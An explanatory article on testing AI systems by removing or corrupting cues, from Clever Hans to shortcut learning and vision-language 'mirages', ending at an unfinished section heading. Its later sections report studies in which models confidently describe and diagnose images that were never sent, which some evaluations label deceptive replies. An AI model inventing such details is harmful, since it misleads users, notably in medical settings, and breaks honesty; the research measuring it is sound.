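# Testing AI systems when a cue they rely on is missing, degraded or misleading

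## What a cue test is

A cue test measures how much a system relies on a particular signal in its input. The tester removes the signal, weakens it or makes it point to a wrong answer, and records how much the system's answers change. Engineers now run such tests on image classifiers, robots and language models. Psychologists used the method first, most famously on a horse called Clever Hans.

In 1904 a former mathematics teacher, Mr von Osten, exhibited his horse Hans in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping his foot, and he appeared to add, read numerals and know which weekday a date fell on. Strangers could get correct answers from him in von Osten's absence, which seemed to rule out a circus trick. That September a commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate signals and found none. Many people wrongly concluded that the commission had confirmed that Hans could think.

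Carl Stumpf, a psychologist at the University of Berlin, then began a longer investigation, and *Clever Hans*, by his co-worker Oskar Pfungst (1911), describes the experiments. In the first series, the questioner did not know the answer. Someone held up a card with a numeral so that only the horse could see it, and Hans got 8% of 49 trials right. When the questioner could also see the card, Hans got 98% of 42 trials right. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans answered 3 of 31 correctly. After each trial, the two men repeated the sum, this time knowing the result, and Hans answered 29 of 31 correctly.

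The next series showed that the help Hans got from people was visual. Hans wore large blinders while the questioner posed a problem from out of view, then stepped forward and posed it again. In the 35 trials where Hans certainly could not see the questioner, he got two right (6%). In the 56 trials where he could, he got 89% right. He wore the blinders both times, so their discomfort cannot explain the difference. An earlier pair of blinders, supplied by von Osten, was too small. Hans strained to look round the edges, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72% of those trials correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it appear that Hans needed no visual help. A test that only partly removes a cue can therefore produce results that look like evidence of ability.

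Pfungst eventually saw the signal itself. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst could then produce wrong answers at will. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. The signal also became less effective with distance. Hans responded accurately up to three and a half metres, got a third of his answers right between four and four and a half, and got none right beyond that.

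### From the horse to the cow classifier

Machine learning researchers use the horse's name, Clever Hans, for a similar fault in their systems. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from marks specific to each hospital. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the marks alone predicted it fairly well. Delzer and Bender also note that several research communities study this fault under different names and seldom cite one another, so it helps to define some terms.

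*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a classifier that has to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. In its training photographs, most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels in desert. A *cue* is any part of the input or the situation that a system can use to choose its output, such as the hide, the hump, the grass or the light. The *core evidence* is the part that makes the answer correct, here the animal. The link between grass and the answer "cow" is a *spurious correlation*, which means it holds in the training data but may not hold in use. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) adds that such a link is non-causal. In this example, grass does not make an animal a cow.

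A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a spuriously correlated cue in place of the core evidence. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which used it to group many scattered failures. The paper defines shortcuts as rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. *Shortcut learning* is the process by which training arrives at such a rule, often because the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended rule.

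*Cue validity* is the share of cases in which the cue points to the correct answer. Suppose the training set has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, with 475 of the cows on grass and 475 of the camels on sand. The background then points to the correct animal in 950 of the 1,000 photographs, so its cue validity is 0.95.

That figure is specific to the dataset and can change with a different one. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it later receives. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides these shifts into three main kinds. Here, x is the input and y is the correct label.

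In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs p(x) changes but the correct label for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and must work at night. In *label shift*, the proportions of the labels p(y) change but each class looks the same as before, as when the classifier is used in a region with few cows. In *concept shift*, p(y|x) changes, as when a new rulebook counts bison as cows and a photograph of a bison gets a different label.

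The cow on a beach involves a fourth idea, *subpopulation shift*, in which some subgroups are rarer in training than in use. Cheng and colleagues split the input into a group feature x₁ (such as the background) and the rest, x₂. They assume that p(x₂|y, x₁) stays fixed, so that cows on sand look the same as before, but let the frequency of each pairing of background and animal change. The labelling is unchanged for anyone who looks at the whole picture, but for a rule that reads only the background, the relation between input and label has changed, because sand no longer implies a camel.

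Some systems fail when a cue they rely on is missing. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger a photo of a cow on an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a photo of a cow by the sea, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

### The test conditions

A tester who suspects that a classifier relies on the grass can change the grass in several ways. The right-hand column of the table shows how a classifier that uses only the background would behave. One that uses the animal would answer "cow" in every row.

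| Condition | What the tester does to a photograph of a cow on grass | What a background-only classifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Leaves it as it is | Answers "cow" |
| Cue removed | Replaces the whole background with plain grey | Guesses, and is right about half the time |
| Cue suppressed | Keeps the meadow but drains the green out of it | Gets worse to the extent that it used the colour |
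| Noise added in steps | Covers the grass with random speckle, a little more each time | Slides towards guessing as the grass disappears |
| Cue in conflict | Moves the cow onto desert sand | Answers "camel" |

The Berlin experiments already included most of these tests. Using a questioner who didn't know the answer, or fitting the horse with large blinders, removed the cue, and moving the questioner farther away degraded it in steps. When a questioner asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the horse had tapped 20 times, the cue conflicted with the correct answer.

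Real classifiers fall somewhere between the two extremes, and the tests measure where. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) ran a modern version of the cow test on 35 vision models. They cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and filled in the holes to make backgrounds without objects. When the models saw only the object, against black, white or plain noise, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points from the original photographs. When six representative models saw only the background, they still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. So current models rely mainly on the object but also use its surroundings a good deal.

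Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects onto backgrounds that matched them less and less. They ranked the mismatch using ten trained classifiers. The last layer of each classifier has a vector (a list of numbers) for every class, and the angle between two vectors indicates how alike the network treats the two classes. They averaged these angles over the ten classifiers to get one scale. Accuracy dropped by 9 to 19 points from the best-matched backgrounds to the worst, and all 35 models showed the decline. Cutting and pasting also lowers accuracy by creating odd sizes and visible edges, so they compared pasted images with other pasted images, which is partly why the size of the drop is trustworthy. The shape of the curves depends on the scale, however, and changed when they ranked mismatch by the meanings of the class names instead.

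Taking a cue away can also improve performance. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compared two models that take both images and text. Removing the background raised LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%.

Conflicting cues usually lower scores the most. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contained some object, and changed the object while keeping the images and correct answers the same. A question about a baseball bat on a baseball field became one about a vehicle parked there. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, fell from a perfect score to about 61 out of 100, and three smaller models fell to around 58. The sample was small, and the replacement objects may have been harder to see as well as less expected. GPT-5 scored 79 on the full benchmark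 of 2,000 questions. Other testers build the conflict into the object itself, for instance by showing a cat with the skin texture of an elephant.

A system can detect the core evidence and still answer wrongly when cues conflict. Bersch and colleagues examined the internals of one network that processes an image as a grid of patches. In some of its errors, many patches pointed to the correct object, but the final step that combines the patches lost that information. Re-weighting the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they had analysed.

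### Two questions

The same manipulation can test whether a system uses the core evidence or whether it behaves acceptably when a legitimate input fails. People often confuse these two questions.

For the first, the tester removes something the system should be able to do without. A cow on grey paper is still plainly a cow, so any loss of accuracy counts against the classifier. For the second, the tester removes something the system was right to use. If fog on the lens hides the animal, no classifier can be accurate, so a low score means little and a high one should worry the tester. The important result is whether the classifier still gives a confident answer or *abstains*, meaning that it declines to answer or reports that it cannot see.

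The background-only photographs show how much the two questions differ. The 13.3% accuracy helps answer the first, because it measures how well the model can guess from the surroundings alone. For the second, the correct guesses are no better than the incorrect ones, since in neither case did the model detect that the object was missing. But ImageNet classifiers have to choose one of 1,000 classes, and none of them means "nothing there". A test of the second kind must let a system decline to choose a class before it can fault the system for choosing one.

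Which question applies depends on what information the system should be allowed to use, which is a judgement about the task. Grass is real evidence of cows, and a ranger with a blurred photograph would be foolish to ignore it. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They also note that people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, although missing surroundings impair people much less than networks. These points are a strong objection to treating all use of context as a defect, but a much weaker one to a test whose designer specifies beforehand which answer the system should still get right and from what information.

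### Why a held-out test cannot settle either question

Developers ordinarily set aside a random part of their data as a *held-out* test set, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part it has not seen. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, because a random split puts the same proportion of cows on grass in both parts.

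The held-out set can hide most of a classifier's reliance on a cue. Suppose a classifier goes by the background on a share r of the photographs and identifies the animal perfectly on the others. If the cue validity is v, the classifier's accuracy is 1 − r(1 − v). In the held-out set v is 0.95, so a classifier that never uses the background scores 100% and one that uses only the background scores 95%. A developer could easily attribute that five-point difference to a few bad photographs. In a conflict test v is 0 and the accuracy is 1 − r, so the same two classifiers score 100% and 0%.

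Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that learned to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have classified these drawings equally well by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Held-out drawings with the same layout cannot show which rule it learned. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position. Varying only the size of the shapes would have ruled out pixel-counting but missed the reliance on position, because a cue test only checks the cue it changes.

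With real data, the held-out score can be far off. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on animal pictures from automatic cameras in the American Southwest. It got 19% wrong on pictures taken on different days at the same camera sites, and 41% wrong at sites it had never seen, though the species and region were the same. Delzer and Bender add that the problem starts before the final test, because developers also use held-out data to choose between versions of a model. If cows on sand are very rare in that data, developers have only a handful of pictures, or none, for judging which version handles them best.

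The held-out score is even less useful for answering the second question. If no camera fogged over while the developers were collecting data, the held-out set contains no fogged pictures, so the score doesn't measure how the model handles them.

New data from elsewhere is a better check, but it doesn't show which cue caused the errors. New camera sites differ in lighting, angle and mix of animals as well as in background. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture down to the animal, the error rate fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones, so a gap remained even with most of the background removed. Identifying the cue responsible requires changing one cue at a time.

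## Why training produces reliance on a cue

Training adjusts a network to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how badly its outputs match the labels in the training data. Anything in the input that predicts the labels can lower the loss, whether or not it is what makes the labels correct. If the core evidence is easy to read, a rule that uses it gets a loss at least as low as a rule that uses a cue. But the evidence is often harder to read than the cue, and then the rule that uses the cue gets a lower loss.

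### When the cue scores higher than the evidence

Suppose a classifier has to sort photographs of animals into two equally common classes. A cue agrees with the correct label in 95% of the training photographs. The animals are small and half hidden, so a rule that uses only the animal's appearance gets 80% right.

| Condition | Cue validity | Accuracy of a cue-following rule | Accuracy of an evidence-following rule |
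|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, as in training | 0.95 | 95% | 80% |
| Cue randomised | 0.50 | 50% | 80% |
| Cue reversed | 0 | 0% | 80% |

The cue-following rule is right exactly as often as the cue is, while the other rule is right 80% of the time regardless of the cue. In held-out data, where the cue is right 95% of the time, the cue-following rule is 15 points more accurate. It becomes 30 points less accurate than the other rule if the cue is random, and 80 points less accurate if the cue is always wrong.

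If the cue and the evidence go wrong independently, a classifier that uses both is no more accurate than one that follows the cue alone. The two disagree in 23% of the training cases, and the cue is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, so the most accurate rule always follows the cue. Looking at the animal only helps the classifier judge how confident to be. It should be about 99% sure when the two agree and 83% sure when they don't.

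*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network trained to tell handwritten digits from 0 to 4 apart from digits from 5 to 9. The experimenters made a quarter of the labels wrong, so reading every digit correctly would score 75%. The digits were red or green, and the colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other. The network scored 91.1% in training, but 23.7% on test digits whose colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A network that saw the digits in grey scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

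Colour and shape together can give at most about 85% accuracy on that training data, so the first network had also memorised some examples. When the experimenters erased the digits and left only the misleading colour, the network scored 9.4%, almost exactly what a rule based only on colour would score.

### When the cue is the question itself

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) apply similar accounting to models that take an image and a question and produce a written answer. They want to explain the *mirage*, an answer that describes an image the model never received. Here the cue is the wording of the question, and the core evidence is the whole image.

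Q is the question, V the image and A the answer. These models train on *cross-entropy loss*, which for each example is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 1 bit if that probability is one half and 0 if it is 1.

*Entropy*, written H, is the lowest average loss that any model can reach with a given set of information. H(A|Q) is the lowest loss for a model that has only the question, and H(A|Q,V) is the lowest for a model that has the question and the image. The difference between them is the *conditional mutual information*:

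I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

This is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. The paper's first proposition is that the best model that ignores the image has an average loss exactly this much higher than the best model overall. The proof uses the standard fact that a model's average loss equals the entropy plus a penalty that is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. A model that uses the image can match the true probabilities given both the question and the image, whereas a model that ignores it can at best match those given the question alone.

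Take yes/no questions where the image always settles the answer, so that H(A|Q,V) is 0. Suppose that people mostly ask whether the banana in a picture is yellow when it is, and the text alone predicts the answer 90% of the time. Then

I(A;V|Q) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

If the text predicts the answer 99% of the time, a model that never uses its images gets 99% of its answers right, and its loss is only 0.081 bits above the minimum. If the text gives no hint, the gap is 1 bit.

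Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training loss cannot identify whether a model uses its images. That is too strong for the 90% case, where the image-reading model has a loss of zero and the image-ignoring model has 0.469 bits left for training to remove. The loss favours the image-reading model, so the conclusion holds only if 0.469 bits is negligible. They acknowledge that their proposition does not show that training will end at an image-ignoring model. They suggest that it might because the language part of the model is trained first, on a great deal of text, so it starts near its best performance and leaves only a weak training signal for the part that handles images. This hypothesis is plausible, but the proposition does not prove it.

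How much an image adds also depends on the subject. The team tested five commercial and open models with and without the images, and the accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points across ten subject areas. Without the images, at least one of the five models answered correctly on 46% of the 4,751 questions. That figure overstates how predictable the questions are, because five models have five chances to guess correctly. On the multiple-choice questions, at least one model was right without the image 61% of the time, while at least one of five independent random guessers would have been right 70% of the time.

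### When the input is missing

The paper's second proposition covers questions that arrive without a usable image. The loss is an average over training examples in which the question is always about the image, so it never includes the model's response to a blank or unrelated image. Two models can give identical answers on all the training data, and so have the same loss, even if one declines to answer when the image is missing and the other invents an answer.

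The model has to produce some output, because its last step always turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it behaves as if it had filled in an image:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here p̂(v|q) is how likely image v is to accompany question q, going by the training data. The model averages its answers over the likely images, so if one kind of image dominates, the result is close to its answer for that kind. If a chest X-ray failed to load and the model was asked about the white patch on it, it would answer as if it had the X-ray that usually goes with such a question. People tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, so answers about missing images would tend to describe something noteworthy too. The team say this fits an earlier result that such answers lean towards alarming findings.

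The proof shows only that the loss does not determine the response. The idea that the model fills in typical images is an assumption, and its answers alone may not be able to confirm it. Averaging the answer probabilities over the images that actually accompany a question gives p(a|q), the same probabilities as answering from the text alone. A model that fills in typical images would then give the same answers as one that ignores images.

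There is some evidence that ordinary training makes models worse at rejecting missing or misleading cues. After further training only on questions with their correct images, one model treated blank or wrong images as valid 96% of the time, up from 45%. Every example in that data rewarded answering rather than declining.

### Changing how well the cue predicts the label

In the examples so far, the training data fixed how well the cue predicted the answer. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied it directly. They gave each training image a texture that belonged to one of the classes. With probability p the texture matched the image's correct label, and otherwise it belonged to a different class. This *match probability* is the texture's cue validity in training. They also expressed it as the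 information that the texture T gives about the label Y when there are K classes:

I(Y;T) = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/(K − 1))

With ten classes, a p of 0.10 is chance and gives 0 bits. A p of 0.75 gives about 1.7 bits, and a p of 1 gives the 3.3 bits needed to identify the class.

They then tested each classifier on four sets of images:

- Matched images, where the texture agrees with the object as often as it did in training.
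- Conflict images, where the texture always belongs to a different class from the object.
- Texture-suppressed images, which keep the object and weaken or remove the texture.
- Object-suppressed images, which keep the texture and nearly erase the object.

*Conflict accuracy* is how often the classifier predicts the object's class on the conflict images, and *texture choice* is how often it predicts the texture's class.

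In the two largest tests, the team left the image-processing networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of them. One used handwritten digits, with ten ways of representing the images. The other used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with seven representations and a faint texture laid over each photograph. The table gives average percentages.

| Match probability p | Digits: matched | Digits: conflict | Digits: texture choice | CIFAR-10: matched | CIFAR-10: conflict | CIFAR-10: texture choice |
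|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (chance) | 61.7 | 58.9 | 5.1 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.25 | 76.6 | 56.8 | 9.0 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.50 | 86.1 | 50.5 | 17.4 | 84.0 | 50.8 | 18.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.2 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 91.3 | 44.9 | 29.3 |
| 1.00 | 98.7 | 0.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 11.4 | 85.5 |
| 1.00, degraded images | 87.3 | 3.8 | 79.6 | 83.6 | 5.6 | 77.3 |

Matched accuracy rises and conflict accuracy falls as the texture becomes more reliable. A developer who looked only at the matched score would choose the classifier that does worst on conflict images. Most of the fall in conflict accuracy comes at the highest values of p. On the digits, it drops by 21 points as p goes from 0.10 to 0.75, and by another 38 as p goes from 0.75 to 1. A likely reason for the larger second drop is that a quarter of the training images still contradict the texture at 0.75, and none do at 1.

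The last row shows that poor image quality did not keep the classifier from relying on texture. The texture in the degraded images still always matched the label, so it was as good a predictor as before. On CIFAR-10, conflict accuracy was even lower than with clean images. When the team suppressed the texture, the classifier trained on degraded images got 12.9% right, little better than guessing among ten classes, while the classifier trained at p = 0.10 got 65.9%. Undertraining does not explain the difference. For one of the networks, a vision transformer, matched accuracy was 89% both with clean images at p = 0.50 and with degraded images at p = 1, but conflict accuracy was 73% with the clean images and 4% with the degraded ones.

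These tests show only how a final classifier uses features that already exist, so to study early learning the team trained whole networks in two stages and changed p in the first. On CIFAR-10, two networks trained at p = 0.10 averaged 30.5% conflict accuracy after the first stage, compared with 8.8% for those trained at 0.75. The second stage used data in which the texture was a strong shortcut. After one *epoch*, a single pass through that data, the p = 0.10 networks' conflict accuracy had fallen from 30.5% to 4.7%, and their texture choice had risen from 6.8% to 82.7%. After 48 epochs, every network chose the texture every time.

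The benefit lasted longer on the digits. After one epoch of biased training, a small network that had started at p = 0.25 still had 63.3% conflict accuracy, compared with 3.2% for one that had started at p = 1. In a separate test on simple shapes, a network that began on random textures reached 81.2% conflict accuracy, compared with 5.6% after ordinary training.

Early training can matter, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that recent data can quickly outweigh it. Someone who buys a carefully trained model and fine-tunes it on their own biased data may lose the benefit of that training within one pass through that data. The textures in these experiments were artificial, and natural cues may be harder or easier to learn. The pattern did hold when the overlay on the photographs was weaker or stronger. As p rose from 0.10 to 1, conflict accuracy fell from 70% to 28% at the weakest setting and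 from 52% to 8% at the strongest.

### Earlier explanations

None of this explains why a network would rely on a cue when the evidence predicts the label equally well. Researchers had proposed several mechanisms by 2020, and later work has refined them.

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of ordinary training to arrive at simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, counted a feature as simpler if a boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. In one test they stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so either half gave the answer. Four standard networks used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs did not change their results, although a network trained on the photographs alone scored 95.4%. In another test, one simple feature was right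 95% of the time and several complex ones were always right. The networks had enough data to learn the complex features perfectly, but they used the simple one and scored about 95% on new data. So a network can rely on a cue even when this lowers its score on ordinary data.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) made "simple" more precise by separating how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it (its *availability*). When a core feature was right 90% of the time and a shortcut 85% of the time, networks relied too much on the shortcut if its signal was 64 times stronger. This over-reliance was greater in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models. Enlarging an object in an image had a similar effect, which may be why backgrounds have so much influence.

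In a toy model from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the spurious cue dominates when βs(2α − 1) > βc, where α is the cue validity and βs and βc are the strengths of the cue and the core feature. At a cue validity of 0.95, the cue dominates if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. At 0.75, it must be more than twice as strong.

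Which rule a network learns also depends on the amount of training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as describing the data in as few bits as possible, counting the bits needed to describe the rule and those needed to correct its errors on the training examples. Suppose that the evidence rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the cue rule but saves 0.2 bits per example. The evidence rule then gives the shorter total only above 50,000 examples. In the example with a 95% cue and 80% evidence, the cue rule is both simpler and more accurate, so no amount of similar data would make the evidence rule's total shorter. In tests on coloured digits with watermarks, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. Marty and colleagues also warn that very large datasets can favour complex rules that depend on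 where each image came from.

The digit-and-photograph result may also be less absolute than it looked. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the highest-ranked components inside networks trained on that dataset and found that the networks do respond to the photographs.

*Gradient starvation* is the slowing of learning about one feature when a network learns another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, describing how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. With cross-entropy loss, an example influences training less as the network becomes more confident of the correct answer. Once the network relies on the cue, examples where the cue is right therefore add little to what it learns about the evidence. If the cue is right 95% of the time, the evidence is right 80% of the time, and their errors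 are independent, the average push towards using the evidence before any learning is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, where 0.6 is the margin by which right readings of the evidence outnumber wrong ones. Once the network follows the cue with 95% confidence, the push is 0.095 × 0.6 = 0.057, about a fifth as strong.

*Gradient Starvation* proved a version of this for a simplified network and two features of unequal strength, where strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. It also tested the mechanism on the coloured digits by adding a penalty that stops the network from becoming too confident. With the penalty, the network still learned the colour but also learned the shapes, and accuracy with misleading colours rose from 24% to 67%. The paper compares the problem to a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow, so a learner can get every move in the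 book right by following the arrows, without learning chess.

More recently, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a similar result for a two-layer network without simplifying the training process. The correct label depended on a combination of two inputs, and a third input was a simple cue. The network learned the cue first and exponentially fast, which then hindered learning of the combination. As the share of examples that contradicted the cue shrank towards zero, accuracy on those examples also fell towards zero. If that share stayed constant, their early evidence suggests that the network eventually learned the correct rule, though it never unlearned the cue. Gradients may not fully explain the preference for simple cues, however. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) discusses findings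 that training methods without gradients also favour simple solutions, perhaps because many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complex ones.

*Underspecification* means that the training procedure can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish this from cases like the 95% cue, where using the cue gives a higher score and retraining should reproduce the fault. In an underspecified problem, different rules score equally well, as shape and position did for the network that had to tell stars from moons. Which rule the model learns then depends on the method's *inductive bias*, the assumptions it uses to generalise from limited examples, and on arbitrary details such as the random seed. D'Amour and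 colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in the seed. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Language models showed the same problem. The team trained copies of one model to judge how similar two sentences are, and every copy's scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the copies differed in how strongly they linked occupations with gender, and the correlation between those links and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) extends the argument to how language models learn to predict text, claiming that the loss gives identical gradients for a shortcut and for the intended rule. A missing image is an extreme case, since the loss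 puts no constraint on the answer. Two copies of a model with the same data, code and held-out score can therefore behave differently when a cue disappears, and the results of a cue test on one copy may not apply to another.

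## Taking away a whole input

The simplest way to measure reliance on an image is to leave it out. The tester gives the same model each identically worded question twice, once with its image and once without, and compares the answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the two responses as M(x, q) and M(∅, q), where M is the model, x the image, q the question and ∅ an empty slot. The tester needs both because the text of M(x, q) looks the same whether the answer came from the image or from the wording of the question.

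Small differences in how a tester removes an input can affect the result. If the tester removes an image and adds a sentence saying that it is unavailable, either change could explain a difference in the score. Some testers send no image, while others, including Ahmed and colleagues, send a solid black one. A model that receives a black image still has something to describe, and can truthfully reply that the image is black.

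The method is older than today's image-reading models. In *natural language inference*, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The second sentence, called the hypothesis, should not be enough to decide this on its own. In 2018, several groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses only, and these *hypothesis-only baselines* scored far above chance because the people who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as using "nobody" or "never" when they needed a contradiction.

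*Question-only baselines* apply the same idea to visual question answering, where a system answers questions about pictures. If most of the sports photographs in a collection show tennis, a system can often be right by answering "tennis" whenever it is asked which sport is shown. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2017 and 2018 which found that such systems often relied on regularities like this instead of the picture.

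Partial-input baselines are new models trained on incomplete data, so they measure how well the remaining text predicts the answer. Removing the image from an already trained model's input measures what that model does without it. A strong question-only baseline shows that a model could do well while ignoring the images, but not that any particular model ignores them.

### Describing images that nobody sent

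Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) coined the term "mirage" in *Mirage* and measured how often mirages happen. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions that refer to an image, with ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to number plates. They sent the questions with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the share of replies that did neither.

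Every model in the test, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average mirage rate above 60%. A lesson plan from the University of Virginia lists rates of 81% for GPT-5.1, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models invented specific details, which differed between models. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd.

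The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. Answering "normal" and giving no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Many of the diseases were urgent, such as heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt falsely stated that it came with one image, so the experiment tested the model's response to a false statement as well as a missing file.

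The rate rose when the team told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as many evaluation prompts do. Most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The models noticed missing images more often in the companies' consumer apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use, but this difference disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

These rates depend on one AI judge, and ten questions give only a rough figure for any single category. People also disagree on such labels. In a study by Ahmed and colleagues, two annotators labeled 140 replies to black images and disagreed on 13. Disagreement at that level can't turn a rate of 80% or 90% into a low one.

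The results OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 look very different. It removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and counted the replies that a classifier labelled deceptive. Its older model o3 gave deceptive replies 87% of the time, and GPT-5 with reasoning switched on gave them 9% of the time. The 9% is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's rate of more than 60% on Phantom-0. The two tests used different questions and judged the replies differently. A model may also notice a missing chart in one kind of request but not a missing X-ray in another, so a low rate on one set of questions is weak evidence about the rest.

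Miah and colleagues tested 14 models in June 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. They showed each question with its own image, with an unrelated image of the same kind, with an unrelated image of a different kind, and with a black image. The reported mirage rates ran from 57.3% to 75.0%. These are percentages of all cases, including the quarter with the correct image, so a model that never declines gets 75%, the highest possible rate. In the cases with a black or unrelated image, the most careful model answered 76% of the questions and the least careful answered all of them.

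Another prompt required each model to classify the image as well as answer the question. The more capable models then caught many of the bad images, while the weaker ones still accepted most of them. The more capable models could therefore often recognise an unusable image, but they didn't do so when given only an ordinary question.

### High scores without pictures

Asadi and colleagues also measured how much of its benchmark accuracy a model keeps without images. Their *mirage score* is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. They calculated it for four models on six benchmarks, three general and three medical. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On individual benchmarks, they kept 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

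The team also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. This is the same as a mirage score above 50%, which is easy to reach when the questions have only a few possible answers. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that got 80% of them right with the images, and guessed at random without them, would have a mirage score of 62.5%.

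The paper's counts also contradict the claim in two cases. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 335 of 1,042 right without images (32%) and 68.8% right with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, it got 38% right without images and 77.8% with them. The images more than doubled the score in both cases. The counts may come from a different run, but they suggest that the model with the best scores also depended most on the images.

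The team then built a question-only baseline by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot accept images, on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. The questions came from the ReXVQA benchmark, which appeared about nine months after Qwen2.5-3B, so they are unlikely to have been in the model's original training data. On a private test set, the trained model outscored all the frontier image-reading models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

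The comparison with the radiologists is uneven because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions written in the same style as the test. Its success shows that many answers can be worked out from the wording and the answer options, but not whether the larger models used the same clues.

### Removing the image silently or asking for a guess

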